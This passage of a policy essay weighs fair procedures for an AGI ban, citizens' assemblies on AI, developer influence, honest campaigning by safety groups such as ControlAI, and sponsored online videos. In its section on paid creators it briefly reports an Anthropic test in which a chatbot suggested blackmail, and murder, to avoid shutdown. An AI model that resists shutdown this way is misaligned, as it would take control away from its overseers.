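A fairer procedure would separate a temporary ban from the rule for ending it. An ordinary legislative majority could impose a two-year ban, as it can pass other laws. If campaigners wanted the ban to continue until 65% of the public agreed to lift it, they would first have to win roughly 65% support for that rule. This would be harder for them, but a ban that has to last for decades needs wide support anyway, or a later government will repeal it.

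### What citizens concluded when they had time

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people who hear evidence for several days and then make recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after a similar but usually shorter discussion. Governments have used assemblies on divisive subjects, and Fortune (2023) credits the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion with leading to successful referendums.

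The closest thing to an assembly on advanced AI took place at EPFL in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who completed the survey, 177 were willing to give up two weekends, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery. The participants heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues, and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

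None of the proposals mentions AGI or a ban. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, so the subject was familiar to the population. The participants did write "AI, good servant, bad master" in their preamble and asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make their own decisions. They also left with a more favourable view of AI.

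The organisers may have influenced that result without meaning to. The main expert speaker came from the EPFL AI Center, which hosted the event, and one proposal was for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel steered. But people can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented, such as the case that superintelligence would be fatal.

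Other forums have asked even narrower questions:

- Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) brought together 503 people in India and the United States. Its guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see most value in them.
- Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups. It dealt with algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing.
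- An experiment that Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes also used a control group. People became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after they had learned about specific uses.

Learning more about AI made people warmer towards it at EPFL and in that last experiment, whereas an hour with Nate Soares at Harvard made people more worried. The difference probably comes from what they learned. Nobody appears to have held an assembly on a ban, but its fairness would depend on the choice of witnesses. It would need to hear from MIRI, a company engineer who expects to control AGI, a doctor who hopes it will cure diseases, and an arms inspector who knows how countries hide violations.

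Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests that citizens should judge how much risk to accept and for what purpose, and leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. Citizens could also agree in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they complied. This division of work is sensible, but it is hard to apply to AGI. An assembly might decide to accept a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, but if one expert puts the chance at 20% and another puts it close to zero, the citizens still don't know whether to allow AGI.

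Landemore wants a far larger process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Online discussions among citizens would come next, followed by national assemblies and finally a global assembly whose conclusions could replace the earlier ones. She admits that the companies' models aren't neutral and that consulting their users would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote many early constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. That comparison works for rules about chatbots, which people can revise, but is less reassuring about a decision to build superintelligence, because there may be no later generation to correct it.

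In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, propose an assembly independent of both companies and governments. They think rival developers would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. Outside evaluators could supply some of that trust, but not if the companies hire them and define what counts as too risky. A global assembly might be a more credible witness. It would have no power to enforce anything, though, and participants from some countries might not feel free to contradict their governments.

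### Developers at the table

Supporters of bridging want developers in the discussion partly because developers understand the systems and would have to follow the rules. Lawmakers who never speak to them may ban something harmless or miss something dangerous. Developers are also among the people affected, so excluding them would violate both theories of legitimacy. The obvious objection is that developers stand to make a great deal of money if AGI development is allowed.

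Fairness requires a legislature to hear developers before it binds them, but it doesn't require their agreement. A court likewise has to hear a defendant but doesn't need his consent to convict him. Cross-group ranking gives developers more than a hearing, because it lets a few company employees defeat a ban that most people want. Campaigners may need those employees' help, but that reflects the employees' power and doesn't make the outcome fair.

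An interested party can influence the outcome long before anyone votes. Meta's forum asked how people should use AI agents, which assumed that companies would build them. A participant could have argued for strict limits but had no obvious place to oppose building them at all. Access to leaders also matters. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the G7 brought AI executives to the leaders' table in France in the summer of 2026. The UN's dialogue in Geneva that July was far more inclusive, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But it had over 3,000 participants in two days, so most of them can't have had much influence.

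Safety researchers can also become too close to the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would hurt the companies much. Bridging carries this danger because its organisers have to stay on good terms with everyone. They could reduce it by publishing what each side refused to accept and by letting somebody with no stake in the industry set the questions.

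Some ban supporters have built bridges with groups outside the AI industry. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes how unions, faith groups, conservatives and progressives wrote a declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its supporters include Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute's president called the movement an "immune response" to Silicon Valley's "reckless race". These groups needed no permission from AI companies to say what they wanted. But the declaration also calls for criminal liability for executives whose companies cause certain serious harms, and a legislature would have to hear from the executives before passing such a law.

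### Whether ordinary people have been left out

Transformer's essay argues that the AI safety movement has mostly addressed its own members. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The essay argues that the movement should make more room for the people AI already harms, such as graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who see traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asked how those designing the solutions could know what he feels.

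A reader of Transformer replied that it makes no sense to give priority to the people most affected by a threat that "maximally impacts everyone". This reader thought unemployment matters but is a different problem. Another reader worried that the alliances proposed in the essay would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, which would especially hurt it under a right-wing administration.

The first reader is right that a content moderator has no greater stake in survival than a programmer. But if extinction threatens everyone equally, that is a reason to include everyone, which the existing movement doesn't do. The remedies would also affect people unequally. A halt to AI might protect a translator's job, eliminate a data centre electrician's job, and delay a medicine for someone in a country with few doctors. Even people who agree about extinction could disagree about which halt is fair,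 and a group with similar backgrounds might overlook some of the harms.

The essay's argument is more about power than fairness. Alex McCoy, an organiser for the advocacy group Humans First, says movements put the people most affected at the centre because they "are going to fight the hardest". Anton Leicht fears that the movement would lose sight of extinction if it tried to address everyone's complaints. Both could be right, since a movement can gain members and lose its original purpose. One commenter wrote that newcomers who don't share the belief in doom are made to feel crazy. Treating newcomers this way would damage a ban campaign seeking many supporters, and it would be fatal to a bridging process, which has to welcome people who disagree.

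### Hiding the main worry

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose the deliberative poll as a standard for acceptable AI persuasion. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains that, under this standard, an AI system should influence users roughly as much, and in the same way, as taking part in such a poll would. Campaigners could apply it to their own messages. But the comparison is based on where people end up, so a lie could pass if it happened to move them in the right direction. A campaigner should also ask whether her method would still work if she told the audience exactly what she was doing and why.

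Sherman says that his main concern is extinction but that advocates "have to take side roads", by which he means talking to people about their children or a nearby data centre. Starting with what the listener cares about is ordinary courtesy, and he explains his reasons openly. The approach becomes deceptive if a parent joins to get safer chatbots, gives money and time, and learns only later that the organisers mainly want to ban AGI. She might have joined anyway, but she should have known their main aim when she decided.

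This objection applies to both approaches. A ban campaigner can talk about nearer harms when her main worry is extinction, and a participant in a joint inquiry can say "there are risks" when she thinks every company should shut down. The others will then sign a joint statement without knowing how much they disagree. A plain demand to ban AGI because it could kill everyone avoids this problem, though it may have other faults.

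### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

ControlAI now tells politicians about extinction at the first meeting, but it once campaigned against deepfakes. Gabriel Alfour explains that, to get its funding going, ControlAI began with several short campaigns that raised extinction alongside other subjects. A critic said the deepfake campaign exaggerated the harm with cherry-picked statistics and gave few arguments. The critic also suspected bad faith, guessing that ControlAI didn't think deepfakes were that serious and mostly wanted to slow AI down.

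Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said a public campaign page can't read like a forum post, and that the page linked to a policy report that made the arguments. He also challenged the critic to say how serious ControlAI had made deepfakes sound, how serious it really thought they were, and whether there was a large gap between the two.

A group can worry most about superintelligence and still sincerely want a law against deepfakes. The suspicion about motives remains unproven, since the critic was guessing and Alfour's replies didn't explain how much the hope of slowing AI had motivated the campaign. The linked report doesn't fully answer the complaint about statistics, because most visitors to a campaign page will never open it.

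The objection matters most to ban campaigns, which benefit from any restriction that slows the industry. A campaigner could avoid it by supporting only measures she would still want if superintelligence were impossible, or by admitting that she has a second reason for her support. Someone running a bridging process has less to gain from exaggerating a particular harm, though she could still use a discussion of deepfakes to recruit people for a cause she hasn't mentioned.

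### Paying online creators

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, which Singh founded, requires creators to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which can include jobs as well as catastrophe.

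A sponsored video can be accurate, but payment makes it harder for viewers to tell what the creator thinks, and many of them watch because they trust the creator. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, said that he wants his viewers to hear a range of views and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who took the sponsored episode as Green's own warning would want to know that. The remedy is to say clearly who paid, who controlled the script, and whether the creator agrees.

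Creators can also mislead without being paid to. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a real detail from Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. But a viewer who sees only the title learns that an AI is linked to murder without learning that researchers had set up a test. An hour of balanced discussion probably wouldn't leave the same impression.

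The industry also spends heavily. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, has raised more than $75 million. That may explain why campaigners want to buy attention, but it doesn't excuse unclear sponsorship. The objection to unclear sponsorship applies more strongly to ban messages because they rely on reaching millions of people. A version of it also applies to bridging, since a company that pays for a public forum can gain credibility from the participants, much as a sponsor does from a creator.

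### Expert authority

ControlAI says on its home page that "top experts" consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", and that we can prevent this by prohibiting superintelligence. A reader could easily think the experts had endorsed both claims. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement said only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside preventing nuclear war. People could sign it without thinking the two risks were equally large, and some signatories, including Amodei, oppose a ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

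One part of the decision, how much risk to accept in exchange for new medicines, doesn't depend on expertise, so a Nobel laureate's vote on it should count the same as a bus driver's. Experts may still tell the public what they would do, since patients reasonably ask their doctors for that as well as a diagnosis.

Bridging can run into the same problem. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed *We Must Act Now*, which called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore objects that society appears in it only as a beneficiary. A joint inquiry between company scientists and their critics could repeat the mistake. If both groups agreed that a 1% chance of extinction was acceptable, they would have settled their own disagreement without anyone else having agreed to the risk.
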